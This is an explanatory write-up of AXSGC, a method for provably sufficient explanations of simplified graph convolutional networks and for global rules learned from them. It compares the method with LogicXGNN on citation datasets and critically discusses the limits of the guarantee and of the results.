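An abductive explanation is the same idea as a prime implicant explanation (a set that fixes the prediction and contains nothing superfluous), applied here to pairs of a node and a feature, such as "the word 'protein' in a cited paper". To test a set S, AXSGC computes the predicted class's lead over each rival c′ in the worst case:

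lead(c′, S) = Σ over pairs in S of δ + Σ over the other pairs of min(0, δ)

δ is the amount that a pair adds to the lead. The second sum assumes the worst case, in which every helpful pair outside S disappears and every harmful one stays. This case would be hard to compute for most GNNs, but in an SGC it takes only addition. If the lead is never negative, S is sufficient. AXSGC starts with all pairs that are present and tries to delete them one by one, keeping only those needed for sufficiency.

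Suppose there are two classes, and four words add 5, 3, 2 and −4 to the predicted class's lead. The word worth 5 is an explanation by itself, because it leaves a lead of 1 without the words worth 3 and 2. Those two words together also leave a lead of 1, so they are another explanation. AXSGC returns only one of these sets, depending on the order in which it tries the deletions. The guarantee rules out insufficient explanations, but when evidence is redundant, an explanation can still omit a word that the SGC uses.

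The guarantee is also narrower than some of the paper's wording suggests. It covers removing words that are present, but not adding new ones, which could favour another class. It also assumes that the connections between nodes stay fixed.

### From guaranteed explanations to global rules

To combine the explanations, Cavalcante and Rocha replace each node with its distance from the node they want to explain. This gives predicates such as "the word 'protein' is in the explanation, from a paper one citation away". A decision tree then learns rules from these predicates, much as in LogicXGNN. The table compares the two methods on the same SGCs, with a maximum tree depth of 12 for both.

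| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity (%) | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity (%) | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100.0 | 6 | 100.0 | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7 | 77 | 78.6 | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5 | 72 | 76.6 | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9 | 31 | 69.7 | 153 |

On the three citation networks, AXSGC had higher fidelity than LogicXGNN with far fewer rules. Its ten most widely applicable rules covered 80% of the papers in Cora, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN's. The experiments used one random seed. The PubMed results need checking, because the SGC's reported accuracy is also 99.9%, which is implausibly high for this dataset.

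High fidelity is easier to reach here because the predicates depend on the prediction. AXSGC needs the predicted class to compute an explanation. With two classes, a word enters the explanation only if it favours the predicted class, so a single word in the explanation reveals the prediction. With more classes, as in these citation networks, each word reveals less but can still rule out a class. Part of AXSGC's advantage over LogicXGNN may therefore come from information about the predicted class. A reader also cannot apply the rules to a new paper by looking for the words in it, because the rules depend on whether the words belong to an explanation that only AXSGC can compute.

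The individual explanations can also be too long to read. The median size was 32 pairs on Cora and 292 on PubMed, where the largest explanation had 45,288. The global rules are shorter, but Cavalcante and Rocha state that the rules have no certificate and that their fidelity is empirical. Each individual explanation is sufficient for its own node, but the decision tree may use only one or two of that explanation's words and combine them with the absence of others.

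AXSGC works only for SGCs with binary features. The team plans to extend it to other GNNs by first training an SGC to imitate them. The guarantee would then apply only to the SGC, so a provably sufficient explanation could still give the wrong reason for the original GNN's prediction wherever the two models disagreed.
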